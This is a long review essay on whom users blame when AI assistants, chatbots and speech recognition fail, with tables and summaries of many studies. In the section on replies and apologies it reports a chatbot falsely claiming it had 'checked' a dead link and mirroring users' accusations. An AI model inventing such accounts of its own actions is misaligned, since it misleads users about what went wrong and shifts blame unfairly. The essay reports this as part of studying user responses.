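| What happens in the story | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
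|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack (first study) | 78 | 45 |
| The same story in the second study | 74 | 50 |
| The user tells the AI to make money by hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |
| The AI tells the user to make money by hacking, and the user does | 57 | 87 |
| The AI tells the user to make money, and the user chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |

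Most of the blame moves from the user to the AI once the AI chooses the method. But at that point the AI has more freedom and the user no longer orders a crime, so either change could explain the shift. Comparing the AI that chooses only the method with the one that also chooses the goal is a better test of autonomy alone, because the user is innocent in both. The ratings barely differ between those two cases. Either extra autonomy stops mattering once the AI picks the means, or participants mainly assigned blame according to who had done wrong. The reasons people gave in the first study do not show which explanation is right, since 20% of them mentioned the AI's autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

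The last two rows show that people also judge humans more harshly than AI in the same role. An AI that chose to hack got 74, and a human who made the same choice got 94. A human who ordered a hack got 87, as did a human who carried out an order to hack.

Two other studies gave participants more parties to blame. In one, the AI's developer had either ignored worrying test results or skipped the tests. In both cases, participants held the developer strongly responsible and rated the user as less responsible, but their ratings of the AI stayed about the same. In the other, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, this description alone reduced blame for the user from 50 to 28.

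An assistant's interface might have similar effects. A user who watches the assistant search the web, open a file and run a program can see several places where something might have gone wrong, while one who sees only a request and a reply has fewer things to blame other than herself.

The tenant's case has the same structure as the first story. She set a goal, and the assistant chose what to put in the summary. If she reasoned as the participants did, she would blame the assistant more than herself. But hacking a bank is obviously wrong, whereas leaving a clause out of a summary is a fault only if a good summary would have included it.

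### When people may not blame the AI

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. In one story, an editor gives an author's manuscript to an AI system, and the text leaks. In another, an AI deletes a business's data. Each participant judged two of four stories and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that ran the AI and the AI itself.

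About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one story. Those who saw more agency in the AI systems they used every day were barely more likely to do so (the correlation was 0.12, with a margin of error that included zero). This is a limited test of perceived agency, because the question was about participants' own AI systems and not the one in the story.

The researchers then told the participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, so they had to divide the fault again without it. In the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, the user's share rose noticeably in 48 and the victim's in 40, with some overlap. Some increase was to be expected because the AI's share had to be reassigned, but in 26 of 95 verdicts the user, the victim or both received more fault than a proportional split would have given them.

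People who regard an assistant as only a tool have ruled out blaming it, so they have to blame a person or a company. In many everyday failures, the user is also the one harmed by the answer. The tenant is both, so the blame that shifted to either the user or the victim in these verdicts would fall on her.

### From stories to real users

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people judging a story about someone else, in which they were told who had chosen what. The tenant can reread exactly what she typed but cannot see why the assistant left the clause out, so she can examine her own part in the failure much more easily than the assistant's. Users are therefore probably more likely to blame themselves than an outsider who knew all the facts would be to blame them.

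But people tend to be easier on themselves than on others. In the loan stories, though, an AI teammate had much the same effect on judgments of oneself and of others, which suggests that an effect found among observers can carry over to the people involved, even if the level of blame differs. However, those participants were also imagining their part.

The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) describes an experiment in which a humanoid robot called Robovie miscounted participants' finds in a scavenger hunt and refused them a $20 prize. Most participants argued with it, and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame. However, participants were confident they had won, so they had no reason to blame themselves. The experiment also did not compare Robovie with a less human or less independent machine, so it cannot show that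 perceived agency caused the blame.

Blaming a machine for a harmful act also raises the question of whether it has real agency. Friedman and Millett's students usually refused to blame a computer because they thought it lacked some quality that agency requires. A user can conclude that an assistant wrote a bad summary without settling that question. Van der Woerdt and Haselager similarly distinguish responsibility for a task from moral responsibility for what one intends and does. The belief that machines cannot be blamed, which mattered a great deal in Lima and colleagues' studies, may therefore do less to stop a user from complaining about a summary.

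But a poor answer also lacks the obvious wrongdoing that led people to blame the hacking AI. A user who gets a vague or incomplete reply has to decide whether anything went wrong before she can ask whose fault it was. It is hard to tell which difference matters more, so the size of the effects in these stories doesn't reliably indicate their size in everyday use.

### Using an assistant as a tool or as an agent

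The evidence still suggests that users will be more likely to blame their own wording for failures in tool-like use, where they type a specific request, get one reply and decide what to do with it. They have a lot of control, and the assistant seems to do little by itself. In agent-like use, they set a goal and the assistant chooses the steps, perhaps opening files, sending messages or making purchases. They are then more likely to blame the assistant when it fails, as Serenko's Office users did when the animated helper acted more on its own.

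Suppose the tenant had asked the assistant to manage her lease, and it had read the document and put the important dates in her calendar. If it left out the deadline for giving notice, she would probably blame the assistant. The omission would be the same, but she would have let the assistant decide which dates mattered.

A user who delegates a task still has some reasons to blame herself. She might think she should have checked the calendar. Once participants could no longer blame the AI in Nguyen and colleagues' story about deleted data, they put an average of 41% of the fault on the victim, who had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. As assistants take on more of the work, users may blame themselves less for how they worded a request and more for failing to supervise.

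None of these experiments tested the prediction directly, which would mean varying how far a current assistant acted on its own and asking people whom they blamed when a request failed. Kim and Hinds came closest, since people worked with a robot that either moved by itself or followed their instructions, but a robot in a cooperative game is very different from a chat assistant. Hinds and colleagues also used a real robot and gave their students real mistakes to explain, but they varied the robot's appearance and rank, not its autonomy. A direct test could give two groups the same summary of a lease, with a clause missing. One group would have asked for the summary, and the other would have left the lease with an assistant that decided for itself to write one. The researchers would ask people whose fault the omission was and count how many in each group pressed the thumbs-down.

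## Blame in conversations with chatbots

A user who gets a poor answer from a chat assistant will probably suspect her own request first, because it is the only possible cause she can both see and change.

### Why a typed request invites self-blame

Older software usually rejects input that it can't use. A misspelled command produces an error message, and an online form marks an empty box in red. A chat assistant accepts almost any wording and answers it fluently, so the tenant had no reason to doubt her request for a summary until she found the renewal clause on paper. Norman's secretaries knew which key they were supposed to press, but the tenant has no such rule for asking about a lease that she could check her request against.

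Writing the request also gives users a lot of perceived control, and in Moon and Nass's experiment, greater perceived control led people to attribute more of the outcome to themselves. According to *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), LLM users also have to monitor how clear their prompts (the text they type in) are, break complex tasks into parts and judge whether the output is reliable. Novices struggle with phrasing and with how much context to give, so a new user who suspects her own wording may well be right.

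Users may also take too much credit for good answers. *The LLM Fallacy* (Kim, Yu and Yi, 2026) argues that people find it hard to separate their own contribution from the model's, and so treat good output as proof of their own skill. The paper offers no data for this, but Moon and Nass's result held for successes too.

No request covers everything. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when people hand whole tasks to AI agents, and it treats vague instructions as unavoidable. Someone who types "fix a piece of code" leaves the agent to decide how. So after almost any failure, users can find something they left out. The tenant didn't mention renewal, but the assistant included the rent and the deposit, which she hadn't mentioned either.

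Answers also vary for reasons largely unrelated to how clearly the user wrote. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which an extra space or an irrelevant sentence changed a model's output. Even an identical prompt can produce a different answer, and students in one study were "alarmed" when they resubmitted a prompt and got a different program. A user who rewords a failed request and gets a good answer will naturally credit the new wording, though resending the old one might also have worked. She would have to send both versions several times to find out, which hardly anyone would do.

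The explanation "I asked badly" is very hard for a user to disprove. If a second wording works, the user can conclude that the first was bad, and if it fails, there are always more wordings to try. The explanation that the assistant can't do the task is much easier to disprove, because a single good answer is enough.

Sometimes a chatbot can't do what a user asks, however the request is worded. O'Brien and colleagues read 500 conversations about Python programming from WildChat, where the chatbot could not browse the web, run code or produce anything but text. Some users seemed to expect it to do these things. The researchers acknowledge that these users may just have been testing the chatbot, but anyone who blamed their own phrasing for the bad answers could have kept rephrasing without success. One of the researchers also describes a user who read in a chatbot's reply that a task would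 take several weeks, and who came back weeks later to ask how it was going.

### Who says the prompt was at fault

For *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, Banks (2025) interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them seven invented conversations in which a chatbot behaves badly. In one, it plans a holiday in Hawaii that includes a hotel inside a volcano and a rare species of flying dog. For every conversation, some participants found fault with the human, usually for not understanding the chatbot's limits or for not walking away. The more experienced users often blamed poor prompting. One complained that the person "did not give clear parameters on what exactly she was looking for".

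Some participants thought the chatbot should have followed up on the holidaymaker's vague request. Banks does not say how many people blamed the prompt. All the participants were judging a stranger in a conversation they knew was made up, and they might have been more forgiving of their own prompts.

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 participants to read three conversations between a chatbot and a woman called Alice, and to describe how they would react to each mistake. About 12% of comments attributed the mistake to the user's input or behaviour when the chatbot gave the wrong time for a booking, compared with 10% when it suggested nursing or teaching to Alice, who had said she liked problem-solving, and 4% when it invented an academic reference. This order makes sense because Alice could have been unclear about her time zone, but it is hard to see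 how her wording could have produced a fake reference.

*Emotional Strain and Frustration in LLM Interactions in Software Engineering* (Martinez Montes and Khojah, 2025) comes closest to having users describe their own failures. It surveyed 62 software engineers about how they felt when an LLM gave a wrong answer. Those who felt angry mostly blamed the LLM, while those who felt disappointed, sad or guilty often criticised themselves for not writing the right prompt. About 28% reported emotions from this second group, but that figure includes people who were merely indifferent, and the paper doesn't report how many blamed themselves. Since 55% reported frustration, annoyance or anger, blaming the LLM was probably more common. Nearly all of the engineers knew LLMs well, so the proportions could be quite different among the general public.

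Some engineers called the first wrong answers "annoying" or "disappointing", then became frustrated when the model repeated the error after they had corrected it or rephrased the prompt. By then some were calling the LLM "stubborn". If disappointment tends to go with self-blame and frustration with blaming the model, some of them may have doubted their prompt at first and the model later, much like the boy with the flowers. This is only a plausible reading, because the survey did not follow anyone through a failure.

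No study seems to have directly measured how common self-blame is among chatbot users. To do so, researchers would have to ask ordinary users soon after a real failure whose fault it was. Asking months later would not work well, because Mittal and colleagues found that unprompted recall among 73 experienced users was a poor guide to how often agents had failed them.

Researchers can't tell from conversation logs whom users blame, either. Two-thirds of the engineers (41 of 62) said they changed the prompt after an unexpected answer, but someone who blames the model might do the same because it is the quickest thing to try. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), which collected users' judgments along with their transcripts, one participant sent 16 follow-up messages and then rated the conversation 4 out of 5, while noting that about 10% of what the model said was inaccurate. Someone reading only the transcript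 could not have guessed the rating, let alone whom the participant blamed for the errors.

Some users may not blame anyone. A few participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* said that nobody was responsible for a chatbot's manipulative behaviour, and others felt that something was wrong but didn't know whom to blame. *Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments that a minor error seems more normal when a chatbot seems more human, since people make mistakes too. Users are then less likely to look for a cause, and they stay more satisfied with the service. These users have no more reason to report the error than users who blame themselves.

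### Users who hold the chatbot to account

Some users clearly do blame the chatbot, and tell it so. *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Erdal, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, looked for WildChat conversations in which users kept coming back to a chatbot's error. It found 24 and analysed six closely.

The title comes from a user who wanted the driver page for a laptop and got three links in a row that didn't work. The user began politely ("I think that link is wrong") but lost patience after the third. Another user, given the wrong number for an asteroid, asked "did you hallucinate?" and pressed the chatbot for an explanation over several messages. A third accused the chatbot of making up websites, called this a "dick move" when the chatbot admitted it, and left. None of these users suggested that they might have asked badly.

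A fourth user, who was more practical, wanted a paragraph about a Canadian court case on a patient's right to refuse treatment, but the chatbot kept getting the facts wrong. After two short corrections failed, the user pasted in 175 words of background. When an old error about the patient's family came back, the user asked for a version that left the family out instead of pointing out the error. Erdal interprets this to mean that the user saw the errors as a limitation to work around, for which nobody was to blame.

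Erdal found these conversations with two searches. One looked for messages that began with words like "no" or "actually", or that contained words like "wrong" early on. The other looked for two chatbot apologies in a row, and produced 19 of the 24 conversations. Erdal included only conversations in which the user treated something as an error at least twice. Someone who thinks "I should have asked for that" will probably write nothing more or ask a new question, so neither search would find her. The thesis can therefore show how some users complain, but not how many blame themselves instead.

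The errors also gave users little reason to blame themselves. Erdal chose errors that users could recognise at once, and a dead link is wrong however the user words the request. The tenant's summary, by contrast, contained nothing false. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, before many chatbots could open a web page to check a link, so users of current assistants may meet fewer errors this easy to spot.

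### Whether better wording would have helped

An experiment with image generators helps to test when users are right to blame their wording. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) gave each of 1,893 people a picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by describing it to an AI system. They randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, the more advanced DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which another model, GPT-4, rewrote the prompts without the users' knowledge. A program scored how similar each result was to the original picture.

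People who used DALL-E 3 with their own wording scored 0.0164 higher on average than people who used DALL-E 2, and their prompts were 24% longer. The researchers then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts. The table shows how much higher each combination scored than DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 2.

| Who wrote the prompts | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
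|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 added 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. Replacing them with prompts written for DALL-E 3 added about another 48%. Wording clearly matters, and people without special training learned to improve their prompts in under half an hour.

One group's gain over the other was small, about 0.19 standard deviations. The change in prompts accounts for nearly half of that gain, or roughly 0.09. This does not mean that bad prompts cause half of all failures.

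The prompts written for DALL-E 3 also did not reliably improve DALL-E 2's pictures (p = 0.56), so a DALL-E 2 user who thought a longer, more detailed description would have improved her picture was probably wrong. Which prompts work well depends on the model, and she could only learn that by trying.

DALL-E 2 users' prompts worked better on DALL-E 3 without any changes, and the people who had performed worst gained the most. Some of their apparent lack of skill was a weakness in DALL-E 2 that a developer could fix.

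GPT-4's hidden rewriting of prompts wiped out 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, because it often added details or changed what people meant. Participants could see only the prompt they had typed, so anyone who got a poor picture had an obvious reason to suspect their own wording and no way of knowing about the rewriting. The researchers did not ask participants whom they blamed, but it would have been natural for them to blame themselves.

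When a user gets a better result by rewording her request, this shows that her wording was one cause of the first failure, but not that she was at fault. A driver can learn to pump worn brakes, but the garage should still have replaced them. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to summarize her lease, and the summary leaves out the renewal clause. If she then asks about renewal and the assistant finds the clause, the assistant, which had the whole lease, could have reported it the first time. She couldn't have asked about the clause without knowing about it, and she wanted the summary to find out what the lease said.

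The people in the experiment were in an easier position because they could compare their own picture with the target and see what was missing. In MIT Sloan's *Study*, an article about the experiment, Jahani says that the findings apply to tasks with clear, measurable outcomes, and that results might differ for more open-ended tasks. Self-blame is most reasonable when the user knew something important that the assistant couldn't have known, as with the person who wanted a vegan recipe but didn't say so.

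### How replies, notices and company statements move blame

An assistant's reply after a failure can also affect whom the user blames. Asking her to rephrase implies that her wording was the problem. A question such as "Do you need to know how to end the lease?" asks for the missing detail without suggesting that she made a mistake. Several engineers in Martinez Montes and Khojah's survey wanted LLMs to ask clarifying questions like this. They were discussing how to make LLMs more useful, though, so the effect on blame is a guess.

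Ashktorab and colleagues designed their study to compare apologies. After Alice pointed out each mistake, the chatbot either just said sorry, expressed sympathy for the trouble it had caused, or explained what had gone wrong. Overall, participants liked the explanations best and the bare apology least. In the booking story, the chatbot explained that it "didn't account for the time zone difference", which makes clear that Alice was not at fault.

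An explanation can also sound like an excuse. Of the people who rejected an explanatory apology, 12% complained that it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem when the chatbot had stereotyped Alice and attributed its mistake to biases in its training data. For that mistake, participants preferred the sympathetic apology.

The study measured which apologies people liked but did not measure whom they blamed after reading them. Alice had also complained before the chatbot apologised. Erdal could find complaints by searching for apologies because the chatbot often apologised when a user objected. A user who blames herself and doesn't complain will usually get no apology, so a well-written apology can't change whom she blames.

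Chatbots can also give false explanations. After the third dead link in Erdal's example, the chatbot suggested that the link "may have changed since I last checked", although it had never checked. That moved the blame to the website. Erdal argues that such replies tend to mirror what the user has implied, as when the chatbot agreed that it had made fake websites. If so, a user who writes "sorry, I should have asked about renewal" may get a polite reply that agrees with her. Newer models might be better at telling her that the summary should have included renewal.

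Many assistants also display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This could make it easier for the tenant to blame the assistant, but it also makes checking her job. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors, for example, faulted a business for ignoring emails about backups. When Banks showed people a chatbot that used someone's conversations to improve itself, five suggested that the person should have known better. Neither study tested a notice about mistakes, so its overall effect is unclear. Users might still blame themselves, but for not checking the answer rather than for asking badly.

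Advice about prompting may have a similar effect. MIT Sloan's article recommends that companies train their staff and encourage them to experiment, which is sensible given the results. But an employee who keeps hearing that good answers depend on good prompts may treat every bad answer as a sign that she needs more practice. *Hallucination as a User Error*, a 2025 blog post, predicts that people will come to see even invented references as the user's fault, for choosing the wrong model, writing a poor prompt or giving an LLM the wrong task. The prediction is based on a few social media replies from experienced users. Few of the comments in Ashktorab and colleagues' study expressed that view.

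Companies can also blame their customers outright. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) examines what crisis researchers call a "mirroring strategy", in which a company attributes an AI failure to the public's misuse of the technology. In the main experiment, 586 people read a news story that blamed the failure of an airline's chatbot on the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. They then read a statement in which the airline denied responsibility and blamed its customers, with or without expressing sympathy for them.

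When the airline expressed sympathy, participants rated its reputation at about 4.3 out of 7, regardless of whom the news story had blamed. Without sympathy, the rating was 4.0 if the story had also blamed customers and 3.5 if it had blamed someone else. Expressing sympathy can apparently limit the damage to a company's reputation when it blames its customers. However, the airline denied responsibility in both versions, so the experiment can't show whether admitting fault would have worked better.

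The participants also read about other people's trouble with a chatbot, and the researchers did not measure whether customers would accept the blame. A customer who knows that she typed an ordinary question may get angrier. One who already suspects her wording caused the problem may believe the airline, especially if the statement is kind, and she would have even less reason to report what happened.

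## Differences between users in self-blame and adaptation

AI systems fail some people more often than others, and people may differ in whom they blame. The best evidence comes from speech recognition, because researchers have measured both how often it fails different groups and how people in those groups react.

### Whom speech recognition fails most

Researchers usually measure speech recognition accuracy by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) reports that the systems' average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap remained when the researchers compared people saying identical phrases, so word choice could not explain it.

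Those systems are long out of date. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine open models on recordings of Americans reading the same sentences aloud. The most accurate model had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2020 ones, because speech read aloud is usually easier to transcribe than conversation. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group in all nine models, though for one, Whisper-large-v3, chance could explain the gap between Black and white speakers (10.2% against 9.4%).

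By Norman's reasoning, people whose speech a system still gets wrong may be more likely to blame themselves when its error rate is low, because they can see that it works for almost everyone else.

Accents show a similar gap. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared standard American or British English with the accent the systems transcribed worst, usually that of people who spoke English as a second language. The average gap in error rates ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. New systems were sometimes much worse than older ones. On one set of recordings, a 2023 system from Meta had an error rate 65 points higher for speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, than an earlier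 system from OpenAI. A product that switches models may therefore become worse at recognizing a user's speech even though she speaks as she did before.

### What people blame when a device mishears them

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a diary of their use of voice technology for two weeks. Most blamed the technology for its errors. Nine said its makers hadn't designed it for accents and slang, and six said it didn't understand their way of speaking. Five (17%) blamed their own speech, for example for being too fast.

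The 17% is not a reliable estimate of how common self-blame is among African American users, let alone among users in general. The researchers chose participants through a screening survey that required, among other things, a belief that errors happened because of the way they spoke. This probably made self-blame more common in the study than it would be without that requirement. The sample was also so small that one person more or less would change the figure by about three percentage points.

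Because of the screening, all the participants were people who thought their speech played a part in the errors, yet most of them blamed the technology. They seem to have separated cause from blame. A person can think that her accent causes the errors and also that the company should have built a product that could handle it. One participant, for instance, suspected that the programmers had entered only common "non-ethnic names".

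The paper blurs this distinction when it concludes that African Americans attribute errors to their race "rather than the system". Its figures contradict this conclusion if "attribute" means blame, and only six of the 30 participants said their race came to mind when an error happened.

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) found stronger signs of self-blame in a survey of 215 speakers of underrepresented American dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and the Gulf Coast. Many knew that the technology had not been made with them in mind but still felt at fault when it failed. A Navajo speaker in Tucson said it never occurred to them that the device might need repair ("I'm always like what am I doing wrong"), then added that it wasn't really the user's fault. Another participant asked, "why am I the only one struggling with this", which is very close to what Norman meant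 by a conspiracy of silence.

Liang and Wassink quote people who blamed themselves but don't report how many did, so it is hard to say whether the two studies conflict. The questions may explain some of the difference. Both studies asked about feelings, but Mengesha and colleagues' 17% comes from a separate question about what people thought caused the errors, while Liang and Wassink found self-blame in open-ended answers about people's experiences and feelings. The Navajo speaker's first reaction was self-blame, and criticism of the product came on reflection. If that is typical, a thumbs-down button that appears straight after a failure will reach people when they are most likely to blame themselves, and a survey a week later will collect more criticism of the product.

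Whether users blame themselves probably also depends on the kind of error. Liang and Wassink cite research finding that women of colour at work tended to feel shame and blame themselves for ambiguous slights, such as being overlooked, but to get angry with others over plainer ones, such as being mistaken for someone else. "Sorry, I didn't get that" is a very ambiguous failure, since the speaker may have mumbled. Other errors are harder to blame on the speaker's pronunciation. When a speaker with an Indian accent read out a sentence about an officer called Boyd, Whisper-large-v3 produced "the 1st day of the 1st day of" over and over.

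### Feeling worse and rating the assistant lower

In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel et al. (2023) tested the effect of errors in a controlled experiment. Over Zoom, 54 Black and 54 white participants tried what they thought was a new voice assistant, while a researcher secretly played its responses. Participants randomly received a version that got either five of its 14 responses wrong (35.7%) or just one (7.1%). The higher rate matched the error rate for Black speakers in the 2020 tests. In the worse version, a request for Lionel Richie's "Hello" brought up Adele's, and a request for a 30-second timer set one for 13 seconds.

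These errors were scripted in advance, so a participant who blamed her own pronunciation for them would have been wrong.

Black participants who got the worse version were more self-conscious than those who got the better one. They also had lower self-esteem and fewer positive feelings, and they rated the assistant lower (4.46 on average, against 5.30). White participants reacted much less. Their self-esteem seems to have dropped less, and they rated the worse version slightly higher than the better one (5.06 against 4.77), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

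The experiment did not directly measure blame. Its test of self-consciousness included statements such as "I am concerned about the way I present myself", and someone could agree with that without thinking she had caused an error. But the results show that people can feel worse about themselves and think less of the tool at the same time, so a user who takes a failure personally may still fault the assistant.

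This is encouraging for developers who ask users for ratings, but it is weaker evidence about complaints that users have to volunteer, because Wenzel et al. asked every participant to rate the assistant. A self-conscious user might give a low score when asked but never look for the feedback form. Silence or praise from other users is also weak evidence that an assistant works well. White participants rated the version that made five times as many errors no lower than the other version, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have missed the problem.

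### How adaptation hides a failure

People adapt to a system whether or not they blame themselves. In Mengesha and colleagues' study, 28 of the 30 participants (93%) had changed the way they spoke so that the technology would understand them. Only five blamed their speech, so at least 23 of those who adapted did not. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 83% repeated themselves when a system failed. At the three sites where the questionnaire listed the options separately, 71% slowed down and 73% spoke louder.

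In Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias*, the writer describes saying her name to Siri as "Clow-dia" three times without success, then being recognised when she tried the Americanised "Claw-dee-ah". A record of this exchange might look like a success after a few failed attempts, even though the successful request used a pronunciation she doesn't normally use. The failed requests would appear as whatever Siri transcribed, so nobody could recover what she actually said unless Apple kept the audio.

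Once a user knows which pronunciation works, she can use it the first time, and the system has no failure to record. One Gulf Coast participant told Liang and Wassink that to get an immediate result from Siri, "I put on my white voice." People may adapt even when no failure has prompted them to. The Acoustical Society of America's *Machine Listening* (2024) describes a study in which speakers of African American English changed their speed and pitch depending on whether they imagined talking to a device or a person.

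When users learn to work around a system's failures, its developer may see fewer errors among them and wrongly conclude that the system has improved. The developer will then undercount failures for some of the people the system serves worst.

Other users give up. About half of Liang and Wassink's participants said that they stopped using the technology when it failed. The researchers interpret this as abandoning it, but all the participants had also reported using voice technology regularly, so many of them may have meant that they gave up for the moment or dropped one product. The four sites differed a great deal:

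| Site | Participants | Felt culturally excluded | Self-conscious about their speech | Stopped using the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 86 | 44% | 17% | 48% |
| Gulf Coast | 61 | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| Miami Beach | 43 | 63% | 26% | 56% |
| Tucson | 25 | 72% | 44% | 80% |

According to Liang and Wassink, the Gulf Coast group expressed the most self-blame and was the most likely to accept the failures and carry on. This fits the idea that people who blame themselves put up with a bad product. But the Tucson group was even more self-conscious, and most of its members stopped. The sites recruited different kinds of people, such as university students and staff in Miami Beach and attendees at a conference of Black engineers in Atlanta, so the differences may have little to do with dialect or region.

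Users who adapt quietly may still be willing to help. In the survey, 75% of participants said they would provide voice samples to improve the technology, and another 18% said they might. People who agree to answer a long questionnaire are probably more helpful than average, but the result still suggests that developers could learn about many hidden failures by asking users for samples of their natural speech.

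### Non-native speakers and beginners

A user's command of English can affect a model's answer even when the request is typed. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests in Chinese and had a model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They then gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models. Fluency had several parts, each scored from 1 to 4, including vocabulary, grammar, spelling and how well the writer developed the ideas. A one-point improvement in one of these parts was associated with answers scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size was associated with an improvement of about 0.21 points.

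These effects are small for any one answer, and not all of them concern English, since a native speaker can also develop an idea poorly. In pairs of requests with similar meanings, better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. Another model graded the answers, and its scores correlated only moderately with those of human readers (0.55).

Still, a user would find this sort of failure very hard to notice. The models rarely copied spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they tended to reproduce a request's weaknesses in vocabulary and organisation. Someone who asks in shaky English for help with a letter may therefore get one that is grammatically correct but slightly weaker than a fluent writer would have received, and she can't see the stronger letter to compare them. If she does suspect a problem, she will probably blame her English, even though a better assistant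 could have written the stronger letter from the same request.

Non-native speakers do criticise technology when researchers ask. Wenzel and Kaufman (2024), in *Designing for Harm Reduction*, cite studies in which non-native speakers found voice assistants less usable and less satisfying than native speakers did. Drawing on interviews with 16 multicultural users and earlier work in psychology, they suggest that an assistant should steer blame away from the user after it mishears her. This might help people who already suspect their accent is the problem, but it still needs testing to show whether it changes whom they blame or makes them more likely to report the error.

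It is also unclear whether beginners blame themselves more than experienced users. Beginners have more trouble wording their prompts, but when Banks's participants judged other people's conversations, the more experienced users were the ones who often blamed poor prompting. A beginner may not know that a different prompt could have helped.

### Gender and age

Findings on gender also conflict. In *Attributions Of Responsibility Toward Computing Technology*, Johnson, Veltri and Hornik (2008) found that women were more likely than men to hold the computer responsible. Their laboratory experiment had 391 participants and also varied the social cues in the interface, but these did not significantly change the gender difference. Women might be expected to blame themselves more than men, because people who expect to do badly show a weaker self-serving bias. In spreadsheet experiments in the mid-2000s,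 Laura Beckwith and colleagues found that women were less confident of their ability than men, although they did about as well.

The two findings may be compatible. Johnson and colleagues studied responsibility for the process and outcomes of using a computer, which can include credit as well as blame. A woman who doubts her ability might give the computer more credit when things go well and still blame herself when they go badly. The experiment is also 18 years old, and women and men have had far more practice with computers since.

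The evidence on age and blame is only indirect. Wenzel and Kaufman cite research in which older adults were more likely to see a voice assistant as a companion, probably because of loneliness. Since people seem to blame a machine less when they feel close to it, these users might excuse its mistakes more readily, but nobody should assume this without asking them. Voice assistants also don't always mishear older people the most. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests, the age group with the most errors depended on the type of model.

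## What users do after a failure

A user who gets a bad answer can try again, work around the problem, give up, tell other people, press a feedback button or write to the developer. Only the last two are explicit feedback. The developer can see traces of some of the other reactions but usually not the reasons for them, so a user who blames herself may look the same as one who has lost patience with the assistant.

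### Trying again and working around the problem

*Should I Give Up Now?* (Tie, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studied 21 students and five professional developers as they built a web page with ChatGPT's help. The researchers counted what participants did after an unhelpful or only partly helpful answer. The participants used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the researchers later repeated the study with new participants and GPT-5.1. None of these models is current.

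| What participants did | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | What a chat log would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the task into smaller steps | 32 | 12 | Narrower requests |
| Reworded the request | 25 | 9 | A similar request |
| Told ChatGPT what it had got wrong | 21 | 5 | A correction |
| Fixed the answer by hand | 21 | 14 | Usually nothing |
| Dropped the request and moved on | 17 | 9 | A new subject |
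| Added code or other details | 16 | 13 | A longer request |
| Looked for help elsewhere | 6 | 4 | Nothing |

Participants told ChatGPT about its mistake in only 21 of 138 cases with the older models and 5 of 66 with GPT-5.1. More often they kept asking questions without revealing what they thought of the last answer. The researchers could count the repairs and outside searches because they had recorded participants' screens, but a developer normally has only the chat.

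The 16 people interviewed for *Feedback by Design* described similar habits. One reworded requests "out of sheer laziness", which suggests that people often retry without deciding whose fault the failure was. Others started a new chat, tried a competitor's model, or accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves because that was faster. A conversation that ends this way can look like a success, since the user asks for something, gets an answer and leaves.

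### Giving up and telling other people

Tie and colleagues report that 17 of the 26 participants in the original study abandoned ChatGPT during the task. Elsewhere they write that 17 had moments when they wanted to stop using it, which is a weaker claim.

The researchers also estimated that the odds of giving up were about 11 times as high after an unhelpful answer as after a helpful one, and about three times as high after a partly helpful one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that people were 11 times as likely to give up. For example, if 5% of people gave up after a helpful answer, odds 11 times as high would mean that about 37% gave up after an unhelpful one, which is roughly seven times the share.

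The paper also reports that each further prompt lowered the odds of giving up by 17%, though its coefficient works out to 16%. People who give up stop writing prompts, so those who persist will have written more of them whatever their reason. The result therefore doesn't show that writing more prompts keeps people going.

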